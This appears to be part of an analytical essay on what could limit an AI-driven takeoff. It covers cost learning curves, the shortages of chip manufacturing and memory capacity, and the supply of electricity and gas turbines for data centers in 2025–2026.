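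Experts may be more useful when they rate a technology's design than when they make forecasts directly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study by Sievert and colleagues, who asked specialists to rate how complex a design was and how much customization it needed. The researchers used those ratings to choose a learning rate from the records of similar technologies. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with 83–100% of the actual costs. The method could help forecast costs for new technologies that have no price history.

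### A worked forecast for solar panels

Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2016 wanted to predict the price of solar panels in 2022. Panels cost $0.58 per watt in 2016, in 2021 dollars, and the world had installed 296 gigawatts. Lafond and colleagues had estimated an exponent of 0.38 from 41 years of data, which means a 23% fall with each doubling. Suppose also that the forecaster somehow knew that installed capacity would reach 1,047 gigawatts:

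$$0.58 \times \left(\frac{1047}{296}\right)^{-0.38} \approx \$0.36$$

The error range depends on how far yearly prices have strayed from the curve in the past. For solar panels, the typical deviation was 0.145 on a logarithmic scale, or about 15%. Lafond and colleagues' simplified formula gives the uncertainty after six years:

$$s = 0.145\sqrt{\frac{(1+0.19)^2}{1+0.19^2}\left(6+\frac{6^2}{40}\right)} \approx 0.45$$

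The fraction containing 0.19 accounts for how one year's deviation tends to carry over into the next. Inside the parentheses, the 6 represents six years of new deviations, and the second term represents uncertainty about the exponent, which is estimated from only 40 yearly changes. To get a 95% range, the forecaster divides and multiplies the central estimate by $e^{1.96s}$, or about 2.4, which gives $0.15 to $0.86.

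The actual price was $0.26, well inside the range but almost 30% below the central estimate. The range extends above the 2016 price, and the formula implies a 14% chance that panels would become more expensive.

In reality nobody in 2016 knew how much solar capacity the world would have in 2022. The forecaster would have had to guess that too:

| Assumption about installations after 2016 | Capacity in 2022 | Forecast price per watt |
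|---|---|---|
| Additions stay at the 2016 level of 72 GW a year | 728 GW | $0.41 |
| Actual installations | 1,047 GW | $0.36 |
| Capacity keeps growing at its long-run rate of 37% a year | 1,996 GW | $0.28 |

The last assumption gives the best price forecast, but only because two errors cancel out. The capacity it implies is nearly twice the real figure, and the extra doubling offsets a price that fell faster than the curve predicted. Solar power grew faster than the IEA projected but still fell far short of a simple exponential.

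### What the tests leave out

These tests mostly cover technologies that succeeded. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of unbroken data on both production and price or cost, which excludes any product that never got past the pilot plant. Lafond and colleagues, who warn of a strong sample bias, began with technologies that had already improved significantly, then removed electric ranges because production hadn't grown. The results are good evidence about products that companies already sell in growing numbers, but they can't show how likely a new product is to become one. Cultured meat and fusion power would not have qualified, and anyone forecasting robot costs has to use a learning rate measured on something else.

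Way and colleagues report that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. Coal, oil and gas cost about as much as they did 140 years ago, since better extraction methods have only offset the loss of the easiest deposits. Capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. Nuclear power became more expensive, even though in the 1970s it was expanding about as fast as solar, wind and batteries have in recent decades. Someone judging by growth alone in 1975 could easily have expected nuclear power to keep growing and get cheaper, as solar panels later did.

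The learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling of production, varies widely even among technologies that improve. Lafond and colleagues estimate a rate of 44% for transistors but only 5% for wind turbines. The choice of model adds uncertainty. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of machines that make hydrogen from water, found that the same learning rate can produce materially different cost forecasts, depending on how much learning is assumed to spread between regions or designs.

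Forecasters also must estimate how soon each doubling will come. By the end of 2025 the world had 2.9 terawatts of solar capacity. If it kept adding 664 gigawatts a year, the next doubling would take 4.4 years and the one after that almost nine. From 1975 to 2022, capacity doubled about 21 times, or once every two and a quarter years on average. That is slower than the yearly doubling that Davidson and Hadshar consider possible for a fully automated economy, even though solar started from almost nothing. But this record doesn't set an upper limit on how fast factories can expand, because growth also depended on subsidies, grid connections and buyers. Battery makers, for example, already have more factory capacity than they can use.

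## Chip factories

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in January 2026 that the total computing capacity of the world's AI chips had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That means it doubled every seven months, while solar capacity took more than two years to double on average. The factories that make the chips have grown far more slowly than computing power. AI companies got much of their extra computing power by buying better chips and by taking over production that used to go to other customers, such as phone makers, but they still ran short of chips in 2026.

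### How companies make an AI chip

An AI chip consists mainly of logic dies, small pieces of silicon that do the calculations, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sit beside them and supply the data. Separate factories make the two, and a step called advanced packaging joins them into one AI accelerator. Nvidia, the largest seller, designs its chips but pays other companies to manufacture them. TSMC, based in Taiwan, makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced logic chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS.

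A logic die starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon about 30 centimeters across. Machines coat the wafer with films a few atoms thick, project a pattern onto it with light, and etch away material along the pattern. They also add traces of elements such as boron to control where current can flow, and polish the surface flat for the next layer. A leading-edge chip needs thousands of these steps and up to a hundred layers, according to Arena Magazine's *Teaching Sand to Think*. This happens in clean rooms because a speck of dust can destroy a chip.

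Yield is the fraction of dies that work. Suppose a wafer has room for 60 large dies. At a yield of 70% the factory gets 42 usable ones, and at 85% it gets 51, about a fifth more output from the same machines. Engineers raise the yield by processing real wafers, finding out which dies failed and adjusting the process. They can't do all of this in simulation, because a change at one step may cause defects hundreds of steps later. A new leading-edge process typically needs a year or two of this work.

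Each wafer also spends months in the factory. Epoch AI assumes that a chip ships about 16 weeks after the factory makes its logic dies and about 8 weeks after packaging. A chip that ships in mid-December therefore depends on logic capacity in late August and packaging capacity in October.

### EUV machines and their suppliers

Printing the finest patterns on chips requires extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. *Chip Manufacturing Constraints as a Structural Barrier to Orbital Compute*, a compilation of industry estimates, says that ASML shipped 48 of them in 2025. It cites forecasts of 64 to 67 for 2026, 80 to 85 for 2027 and a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade. If these secondhand figures are about right, growth in shipments would slow from around 36% in 2026 to less than 10% a year by 2030.

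ASML depends on a long chain of suppliers for its machines. The light source comes from San Diego, the stage that holds the pattern from Connecticut, and the optics from the German company Zeiss. A shortage of any of these parts can delay the whole machine, so ASML can't double its output just by doubling its own assembly halls.

In June 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that the company was short of equipment for advanced chips and that equipment makers blamed missing components (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). Six weeks later, its finance chief, Wendell Huang, told investors that TSMC foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans (TSMC, 2026, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*). Both statements can be true, because Huang explained that TSMC works with its suppliers well in advance, so its plans presumably already reflect what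 they can deliver. His statement is therefore weak evidence of how fast TSMC could grow if it suddenly wanted twice as much equipment.

### TSMC's shortage

TSMC's factories for 3-nanometer chips, the generation that includes the newest AI processors from Nvidia and Google, ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025. By the end of that year they were near or above 100%, CNAS reports, partly because TSMC delayed maintenance. In November 2025 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that demand for advanced chips was about three times what TSMC could produce. Customers have booked all of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometer chips, the next generation, through 2028, and a planned factory in Arizona sold out before construction began.

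Wei has become vaguer about when the shortage will end. In April 2026 he said that supply would not meet demand until 2027. In June he told shareholders that meeting demand would take a long time (Morales, 2026, in *Tom's Hardware*). In September, 3- and 2-nanometer chips and advanced packaging were all still in short supply, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026).

TSMC is building at a faster rate than ever before. It plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, about 70–80% of it on advanced logic. A Chinese transcript of its October earnings call lists nearly 25 construction projects around the world. TSMC has finished the building for its second Arizona factory, is installing equipment there, and has moved the start of volume production up to the third quarter of 2027. An additional 3-nanometer factory in Tainan, Taiwan, should start volume production in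 the first half of 2028. TSMC is also considering Texas, and is discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk plans to build.

None of these projects helps much in 2026. A new factory takes two to four years to build, according to CNAS. TSMC says that a completely new generation of chips takes five to seven years to go from the start of development to high-volume production, with "no shortcuts." In the meantime, it is converting machines that made 5-nanometer chips to make 3-nanometer ones, and getting more wafers out of existing lines. Its revenue was on course to grow 44% in 2026, according to *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026). But newer chips sell for higher prices, so the number of wafers has probably grown much less.

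### Why chipmakers didn't build earlier

ChatGPT came out in late 2022, early enough for chipmakers to build factories for 2026, but TSMC and the big memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. CNAS traces this caution to the pandemic, when customers placed duplicate orders to secure chips. Manufacturers expanded to meet demand that turned out not to exist, and lost money. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has admitted to being "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real, because an expensive factory without customers would be a disaster for the company.

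The shortage of 2026 is therefore partly the result of a business decision made three years earlier. More confidence in AI might have prevented it, though better engineering wouldn't have. This matters for forecasts of AI takeoff because work on a new factory starts when someone with enough money believes in the demand. An AGI that visibly earned large profits could remove much of the doubt about demand, but it couldn't recover the years already lost because nobody had placed the orders.

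### Memory for AI, phones and PCs

Phones and PCs use ordinary working memory, called DRAM. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked DRAM dies, which let an AI chip move data in and out much faster. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominate the market. More than 20 significant producers competed in the 1990s, but cycles of shortage and overbuilding bankrupted one after another, and the survivors have been slow to invest.

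HBM needs three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, so each extra gigabyte for an AI chip uses wafers that could have supplied three or four gigabytes to phones and PCs. CNAS reports that AI now accounts for most DRAM demand. Each generation of AI chip also uses more HBM than the last. Chipmakers used to fit more memory on each wafer year after year, but that progress has stalled over the past decade.

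Prices of some kinds of DRAM rose more than 600% during 2025, and prices of flash memory, which phones and servers use for storage, rose more than 300%. In the spring of 2026, analysts expected PC sales to fall 11% and smartphone sales 13% that year because of the shortage. Wei suggested in June that PC makers might respond by putting less memory in their computers. Meta said it would keep older data centers running longer because it couldn't get enough new servers.

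SK Hynix's chief executive has said that the memory shortage could last until 2030. Memory makers benefit from high prices and have some reason to encourage customers to sign long contracts, but new factories do take years to build, and the companies only began investing heavily again in 2026.

### Packaging grew much faster

Advanced packaging was the main constraint on AI chips in 2023. TSMC's version, CoWoS, places logic dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) side by side on a layer of silicon that connects them. Epoch AI uses industry estimates that CoWoS capacity rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, almost a fivefold increase. According to market rumors, it may reach at least 200,000 in 2027 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*).

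Packaging needs less precise equipment than logic, and its machines have lead times of seven to nine months rather than years. That probably explains most of the difference. But growth didn't end the shortage. CNAS describes reports that analysts lowered their estimate of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million because there was too little CoWoS capacity.

Chip production can sometimes grow quickly. TSMC increased its CoWoS capacity by a factor of about 2.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, when customers wanted more of a step that already worked and its equipment was available within a year.

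### Where the extra computing power came from

Three things can increase the computing power of the AI chips sold each year: factories can make more wafers, AI can take a larger share of them, and each wafer can provide more computing power. The growth factors multiply:

$$\text{growth in computing power} = \text{wafers} \times \text{AI's share} \times \text{power per wafer}$$

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for Nvidia show how much came from better chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures computing power in H100-equivalents, comparing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second with that of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. In the third quarter of 2022 Nvidia sold about 221,000 AI chips, equivalent to 74,000 H100s. In the same quarter of 2024 it sold 1.07 million, equivalent to 832,000. The average growth per year was:

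$$2.19\ \text{(more chips)} \times 1.53\ \text{(better chips)} \approx 3.35$$

Better chips alone would have produced growth of about 50% a year. The remaining factor of 2.2 is far more than the growth in factory capacity, which the industry association SEMI has projected at 14% a year for the most advanced chips. Most of the additional chips must therefore have come from an increase in AI's share of the wafers.

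Growth has since slowed. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with about sixfold growth in 2023. (The earlier doubling time of seven months is for the total stock of chips, not new sales.) Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

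### When AI can't take a larger share

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. AI can hardly take a larger share of packaging or HBM, so using more of either already depends on new capacity. It can still take a larger share of logic wafers for a time.

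If sales of AI computing power keep growing by a factor of 2.5 a year and each wafer provides 1.5 times as much computing power as the year before, the number of wafers used for AI has to grow by a factor of 2.5/1.5 ≈ 1.67 a year. If total production of advanced wafers grows by 14% a year, AI's share has to grow by a factor of 1.67/1.14 ≈ 1.46 a year. Starting from 12% in 2025, that share would reach 26% in 2027, 55% in 2029 and 80% in 2030. In 2031, AI would need more advanced wafers than the world's factories produce.

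After that, computing power could grow only as fast as factories expand and chips improve, by a factor of 1.14 × 1.5 = 1.71 a year. The table shows how the answer changes if factories expand faster.

| Growth in advanced wafers | Years from 2025 until AI needs all of them | Growth in AI computing power afterwards | Doubling time afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% a year | 5.6 | 1.71 times a year | 15.5 months |
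| 18.2% a year | 6.2 | 1.77 times a year | 14.5 months |
| 30% a year | 8.5 | 1.95 times a year | 12.5 months |

The slowdown would probably begin sooner than the table suggests. AI can't take every wafer, because data centers also need ordinary processors and networking chips, and phone makers have long-term contracts. TSMC reserves capacity for reliable customers such as Apple even when others would pay more. The 12% is also an average over several generations of technology. On the newest production lines, AI demand is already starting to reach total capacity, according to CNAS.

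The assumption that computing power per wafer grows 50% a year may also be generous, because some of the gain per chip comes from using more silicon. Nvidia's B200 can do a little more than twice as many operations per second as an H100, but it has two large logic dies instead of one, so the gain per wafer is much smaller. If computing power per wafer grew only 25% a year, AI would need every advanced wafer by 2029.

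Counting operations alone understates growth in computing capacity for some uses. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The larger figure also accounts for memory and the speed at which chips exchange data. A company could therefore serve many more customers even after growth in its raw computing capacity slowed.

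### How much computing power skilled workers could allow

Negele and colleagues examine what could limit the growth of chip manufacturing capacity over a decade, and express the result as cumulative computing capacity in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). They conclude that shortages of skilled people make it unlikely that manufacturing growth alone will bring the total above 10³⁶ FLOP by 2034, but they still consider a large expansion plausible.

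It's hard to tell from the number alone how restrictive that limit is. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, or 6.3 × 10²² in a year. Reaching 10³⁶ would therefore take about 16 trillion H100s running for a year:

$$\frac{10^{36}}{6.3 \times 10^{22}} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{13}$$

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates put the stock of AI chips at about 5 million H100-equivalents by September 2024. If the stock has grown 2.6- to 3.3-fold a year since then, it would reach 40 to 75 million by the end of 2026. Starting from 50 million and growing 2.5-fold a year, it could perform about 5 × 10³³ operations by the end of 2034, or half a percent of the 10³⁶ limit. To reach the limit by then, the stock would have to grow about fivefold a year for eight years. Even the computing power used to train the most notable AI models, which has grown unusually fast, increased only 4.1-fold a year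 from 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

On this reading, the estimate by Negele and colleagues rules out only very fast growth in chip production. It counts against forecasts in which AI needs something like 10³⁶ FLOP and gets it by 2034, but it leaves plenty of room for the present trend to continue. (Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* also considers chip manufacturing, as one of four possible limits on training.)

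If a shortage of skilled people limits the expansion of chip factories, AGI would be unusually helpful, because it could do much of the work of process engineers and planners. The limit would then apply mainly to the years before AGI. AGI would help much less if the limit comes from machines and construction.

### A chip engineer's case for slow growth

An engineer who builds AI models for a Samsung chip factory in the United States takes the second view. The engineer estimates that AI able to do all digital office work at ten times human speed would raise growth in leading-edge capacity from 14% a year to between 16.8% and 18.2%, and growth in overall chip production from 7% to between 8.4% and 9.1%. The engineer expects that adding capable humanoid robots would make little difference.

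On this argument, AI would speed up only part of the work. It could find the causes of defects sooner, plan construction better and train technicians faster. ASML and its suppliers would still have to make precision parts, concrete would still take about a month to harden, and new equipment would still need weeks or months of testing. Robots would add little because wafers already move through leading-edge factories automatically, and people mainly do maintenance and repairs. The engineer doesn't consider technicians a lasting bottleneck, since entry-level training can take as little as eight weeks and a full qualification about two years.

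That conflicts with what Negele and colleagues say about labor, though perhaps less than it seems. Technicians who can replace a pump are easier to train than engineers who know why a yield has dropped. If experienced engineers are the scarce group, the imagined AI would supply plenty of their expertise.

The case about yield is stronger. Suppose a new process needs six rounds of improvement, each with three months of processing wafers and one month of analysis, for a total of 24 months. If AI made the analysis instant, the work would take 18 months, which is 1.33 times as fast. AI could save more time by learning more from each wafer so that fewer rounds were needed, but it would still have to wait for the wafers to be processed.

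The figures for growth have less support. The engineer calls the 20–30% increase "ultimately a guess" based on personal experience, and applies it to the 14% baseline:

$$14\% \times 1.2 = 16.8\%, \qquad 14\% \times 1.3 = 18.2\%$$

EUV shipments provide one check on the 20–30% limit. The engineer gives ASML's output as both 65 machines a quarter and 65 a year. Only the yearly figure is close to the 48 machines shipped in 2025 and the 64 to 67 expected in 2026. If capacity grows in proportion to the machines added, 20–30% faster growth requires 78 to 85 machines a year instead of 65. Forecasters already expect ASML to ship 80 to 85 in 2027, without AGI. Capacity won't grow by quite the same proportion, because those machines will join a larger stock and newer chips need more EUV steps. Still, 20–30% seems a low limit for AGI when ordinary demand is expected to produce a similar increase in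 shipments in a year.

The engineer would reconsider if AI helped ASML increase its output from about 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years. That would be strong evidence, but growth could far exceed 18% without an increase that large. Under the same assumption, 130 machines a year would double the growth rate to 28%.

The estimate also leaves out AGI's effect on investment. AI that could do all office work would make advanced chips extremely valuable, and their buyers could pay ASML's suppliers to build new factories in advance of orders. This investment would take several years to affect chip production, so a small increase is plausible over the next two or three years, the period covered by the engineer's 20–30% figure. But the essay is about the next decade, and the figure is much less convincing over that period.

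Small differences in growth add up, but slowly. Over ten years, capacity would grow by a factor of 3.7 at 14% a year and 5.3 at 18.2%. If the engineer is right, an AI takeoff that depended on many more chips would take decades, though one driven by better algorithms might not take as long.

### Would chips hold up an industrial explosion?

Binder estimated that a fully automated economy could double in about a year, which led commenters on the first part of the series to argue about chips. One had expected leading-edge chip production to be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital, and thought it could be tricky to double that production every year with current technology. But the commenter thought this difficulty was unlikely to prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion.

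Binder replied that chips make up too small a fraction of the necessary capital to be the bottleneck, even under pessimistic cost assumptions, and that the economy can compensate for long equipment lead times by building a larger chip industry. The commenter answered that the outcome depends on whether a huge increase in spending can overcome the difficulty of expanding such a complex industry, and suggested that chips might become the bottleneck at the fourth doubling rather than the first.

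The logic figures partly support that suggestion. Raising AI's share of advanced wafers from 12% to 100% would multiply its supply by 8.3, or slightly more than three doublings. AI could get that far without new factories, at least for logic, but this would leave no advanced wafers for anyone else. A fourth doubling would require more wafers or better chips.

Building more capacity early is a good answer to long lead times if someone can do it. But if ASML's shipments had to double each year from 65 in 2026, the company would need to deliver about 1,000 machines in 2030, ten times the number forecasters expect. Binder acknowledged not having studied chips in detail, and said that the data might hide a bottleneck inside a larger industry. That seems a real possibility. The tables describe the American economy in 2017, about two years before companies began selling chips made with EUV machines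 in volume. An average for the whole semiconductor industry also can't show whether one Dutch company and its suppliers can expand quickly enough.

According to another comment, expanding EUV production may be hard, but it may be much easier to make more chips with older technology, which doesn't need EUV machines. Research on chip design makes this look feasible. For typical AI work, moving from 12-nanometer to 3-nanometer technology improves performance by at most about 2.9 times if the die stays the same size, and a chip designed specifically for AI can make up some of that difference. The older chips would use more electricity and silicon for the same work, and they would still need memory, which is already scarce.

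The number of chips an industrial explosion would need depends mainly on how much computing power it takes to replace a worker. Binder assumes that a server with eight AI chips could replace more than a hundred workers. At that rate, 50 million H100-equivalents could do the work of more than 600 million people, and chips would be a minor concern at first. Binder concedes that growth could slow considerably if AI needed a thousand times as much computing power. The same chips would then replace only about 600,000 people.

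## Electric power for data centers

A company that has enough chips still needs electricity to run them. An Nvidia H100 draws about 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that its share of cooling, networking and other equipment brings the total to about 1,700. At that rate, 100,000 H100s need 170 megawatts. Some developers now plan sites of several gigawatts, and each would use the output of several large power plants.

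### What a site needs before it can run

Data center developers who want a lot of power day and night often use gas turbines. If the power comes from the grid, the local utility has to check that its lines can carry the extra load, and sometimes has to build new ones. Transformers then lower the voltage to a level that servers can use, and switchgear cuts off faulty circuits. The developer also needs permits from the local government.

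Northern Virginia is the largest data center market in the world. New data centers there wait up to seven years for power, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Epoch AI collected the table's other figures for the grid in 2024.

| Requirement | Wait | Year of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New large gas turbine | About 5–6 years | 2026 |
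| Power supply for a data center in Northern Virginia | Up to 7 years | 2025 |
| Grid connection for a new power plant | About 5 years | 2024 |
| Transformer | Up to 2 years | 2024 |
| New long-distance power line | About 10 years | 2024 |
| Permits and local consent | Depends on the place | |

The wait for transformers may have grown since then. GE Vernova (2026), an American maker of turbines and grid equipment, said in July 2026 that its grid division had $41 billion in unfilled equipment orders, up 69% in a year, partly because the company bought a transformer maker. Those orders equal almost three years of the division's expected revenue. Developers can pursue most of these steps at the same time, so the slowest one largely determines when a data center opens.

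### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast

In 2024 the computing power used to train the largest AI models was growing about fourfold a year, and Epoch AI examined whether that could continue until 2030. It estimated how large a training run each of four possible limits would allow, and concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be possible by 2030. Such a run would exceed that of OpenAI's GPT-4 by about the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's.

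| Limit | Largest training run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power, at a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, at sites spread across the United States | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Unavoidable delays within the computation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

To estimate how much power a run would need, Epoch AI started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long:

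$$27\ \text{MW} \times \frac{5{,}000}{4 \times 2 \times 3} \approx 5.6\ \text{GW}$$

The supply estimate began with the roughly 40 gigawatts of capacity at all US data centers. Growth of 15% a year would bring that to about 90 gigawatts by 2030, of which ordinary computing would need 60, leaving 30 for AI. Epoch AI guessed that the largest company would have a third of the AI capacity and could devote 80% of its share to one training run, or about 8 gigawatts. The estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 2 to 45 gigawatts.

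Epoch AI estimated the chip limit by projecting how many leading-edge wafers factories would make by 2030, assuming that about 20% would go to data center processors, and dividing those among competing companies. In the middle case, one company could train on the equivalent of 100 million H100s, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That was over four times the compute of the training run projected from the trend, while the estimated power supply was only slightly above what that run needed. Epoch AI therefore expected power to limit training first and chips second.

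That ranking was weak because the two ranges overlap almost entirely. The power estimate also relied on forecasts by utilities and analysts, who were mostly predicting demand rather than estimating how fast anyone could build. Epoch AI acknowledged this and called its assumption conservative. It thought a company willing to pay for new power stations could get much more power if it planned three to five years ahead.

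### Power and chips both ran short

The ranking looked right in 2025, when CSIS reported that access to advanced chips had become a secondary concern because the largest cloud companies couldn't get enough electricity to run the chips they already owned. By 2026, though, chips were scarce too. Epoch AI had expected packaging and memory to limit chip production and thought wafers probably wouldn't, but TSMC's most advanced wafers were also sold out.

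The shortages of chips and power seem to have been similarly severe in 2026, with some companies waiting for chips while others waited for a grid connection. AI companies competed hard for chips, which they would have had little reason to do if power had been so scarce that they couldn't plug them in. Developers also paid large premiums for fast power, which suggests that chips weren't a much tighter limit either.

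Developers also demanded more power than Epoch AI had assumed. Epoch's central estimate implied that US data centers would add roughly 8 gigawatts a year, while McKinsey's *Powering AI* puts the current pace of building at the equivalent of almost 30 gigawatts a year.

### The queue for gas turbines

GE Vernova had 116 gigawatts of gas turbines under contract at the end of June 2026, up from 100 three months earlier. In that quarter it signed contracts for 20 gigawatts and shipped 3. Its chief executive, Scott Strazik, said that output had now reached a rate of 20 gigawatts a year. At that rate, the company would need almost six years to fill the contracts:

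$$\frac{116\ \text{GW}}{20\ \text{GW per year}} = 5.8\ \text{years}$$

The wait should be somewhat shorter, because GE Vernova plans to make 24 gigawatts in 2028 and 30 in 2030. If output rises steadily between those dates, total output would reach about 113 gigawatts by the end of 2030, and the company would fill the last of the contracts early in 2031, a wait of about 4.6 years. Consistent with this estimate, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that the company is taking reservations for delivery in 2031.

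Only 53 of the 116 gigawatts are firm orders. The other 63 are places on the production schedule that customers reserve with down payments. The firm orders alone would take less than three years to build, so the wait could shrink quickly if many customers gave up their places. About 20% of the contracted capacity is for data centers. That share understates AI's influence, since utilities also buy turbines partly to supply data centers.

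Wood Mackenzie's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis* put global orders at 110 gigawatts at the end of 2025, compared with manufacturing capacity of 60 to 70 gigawatts a year. The 110 gigawatts are probably one year's orders rather than the whole queue, because manufacturers could fill them in less than two years and Wood Mackenzie reports lead times of six years. GE Vernova alone had 83 gigawatts under contract at the time. In S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026), an executive at Mitsubishi Power, a Japanese competitor, also described demand of more than 100 gigawatts a year, triple the level before the pandemic. If so, customers ordered 40 to 50 gigawatts more in 2025 than the industry could make in a year, which lengthened the queue by seven to ten months.

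Turbine prices have risen along with wait times. Wood Mackenzie expects turbines to cost $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, about three times as much as in 2019. It estimates that the turbine makes up 20–30% of the cost of a combined-cycle plant, which uses the turbine's exhaust heat to drive a second generator with steam. At that price, a whole plant would cost $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt. Utility Dive reported that the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research group, found that "gas turbine prices" had risen from roughly $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months. Those figures make more sense as prices for whole plants.

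Epoch AI's 2024 figure for a gas plant was about $900 per kilowatt. H100s cost about $17,000 for every kilowatt they use, so the increase in the plant's cost to $3,000 per kilowatt equals about 12% of the price of the chips.

### Why manufacturers expanded slowly

According to Utility Dive, demand for turbines during the dot-com boom came from a single sector and then collapsed, leaving the whole industry with too many factories. Manufacturers therefore had reason to wait until customers were willing to commit money, much as chipmakers did after the pandemic.

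GE Vernova still looks cautious. Going from 20 gigawatts a year to 30 by 2030 means growing about 11% a year, a rate at which doubling takes almost seven years. The company plans to do this mostly by adding machines to its existing factories, using customers' down payments. In the first half of 2026 it returned about $4 billion to shareholders and spent $1.4 billion on research and capital investment combined. It also profits from scarcity, as new orders in that half were priced more than 20% higher than those at the end of 2025. Its competitors are expanding too. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries plans to double its capacity through 2028, and Siemens Energy now runs important factories around the clock.

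Money alone wouldn't remove the delay. Wood Mackenzie identifies the blades in the hottest part of the turbine as the critical bottleneck. Manufacturers cast each blade as a single crystal of metal so it can withstand the heat, and only a handful of suppliers worldwide can do this in large numbers. Skilled workers are also scarce. An Electric Power Research Institute manager told Utility Dive that restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz would probably affect the supply of components too.

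### Ways around the queue

Some developers have bought older equipment. EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* (2026) quotes a turbine services executive who described the secondhand market as "very, very hot right now". In April 2026 the manufacturer PROENERGY agreed to supply the data center developer Crusoe with 13 generator sets of 50 megawatts each, built around overhauled aircraft engines. PROENERGY plans to deliver all 650 megawatts by summer 2027. This source can't grow indefinitely because airlines retire a limited number of engines.

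Some data centers generate power on site, which lets many projects largely bypass the utility grid, according to University of Houston researchers. Elon Musk's xAI rented gas generators that trucks could deliver to its Memphis data center, because a grid connection would have taken too long. Bloom Energy's fuel cells also let data centers avoid that wait. But projects that generate their own power may still have to wait for turbines. SB Energy's planned 9.2-gigawatt gas plant in Portsmouth, announced in February 2026, could need 24 to 30 large turbines, almost half of GE Vernova's annual output measured in gigawatts.

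Solar panels with batteries need no turbines, and Epoch AI estimated that a solar plant takes less than two years to build. The world added 664 gigawatts of panels in 2025. Even if these average only 15% of their rated output, they provide about 100 gigawatts of continuous power, which is more than the capacity of all the turbines that manufacturers can make in a year.

A data center that runs on solar power needs another source of electricity at night and in bad weather. A one-gigawatt data center that relied on batteries for 16 hours a day would need 16 gigawatt-hours of storage. At the average 2025 price of $70 per kilowatt-hour for stationary battery packs, the packs would cost about $1.1 billion, which is small compared with the $17 billion for a gigawatt's worth of H100s. A complete storage system would cost more, and a week of cloud would still require a backup generator or a grid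 connection. The solar plant would also need a lot of land.

Flexible demand helps when the grid is under most strain. eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* describes advice to the US energy secretary that companies could send some users' requests to data centers in regions with spare power, if a short delay doesn't matter. The advisers still saw a need for power plants that can run at any time. A company could also combine several smaller power supplies for one training run, though it would need very fast connections between the sites. Epoch AI calculated that even if data centers across the United States had to synchronize over an 11,000-kilometer loop of cable, the distance would add only about a tenth of a second to each exchange.

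Developers have built less abroad than the power shortage might suggest. In May 2025 the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Gulf states are offering energy and capital to attract developers, but American projects still move faster than those in most other countries. In Europe, all the major AI data centers that companies have announced appear to contain less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana.

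### Local opposition and financing

The Carnegie Endowment lists political opposition, permitting rules and grid capacity among the constraints tightening in the United States. Some communities have imposed moratoria on data centers, and a headline in the newsletter Faster, Please! refers to lawsuits that call the moratoria unconstitutional. ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026) links to a report that SpaceXAI could be fined $6.1 million over its data center in Mississippi and faces a new legal dispute about the site's gas turbines. Renting generators may therefore save years of waiting for the grid but cause trouble with neighbors or regulators.

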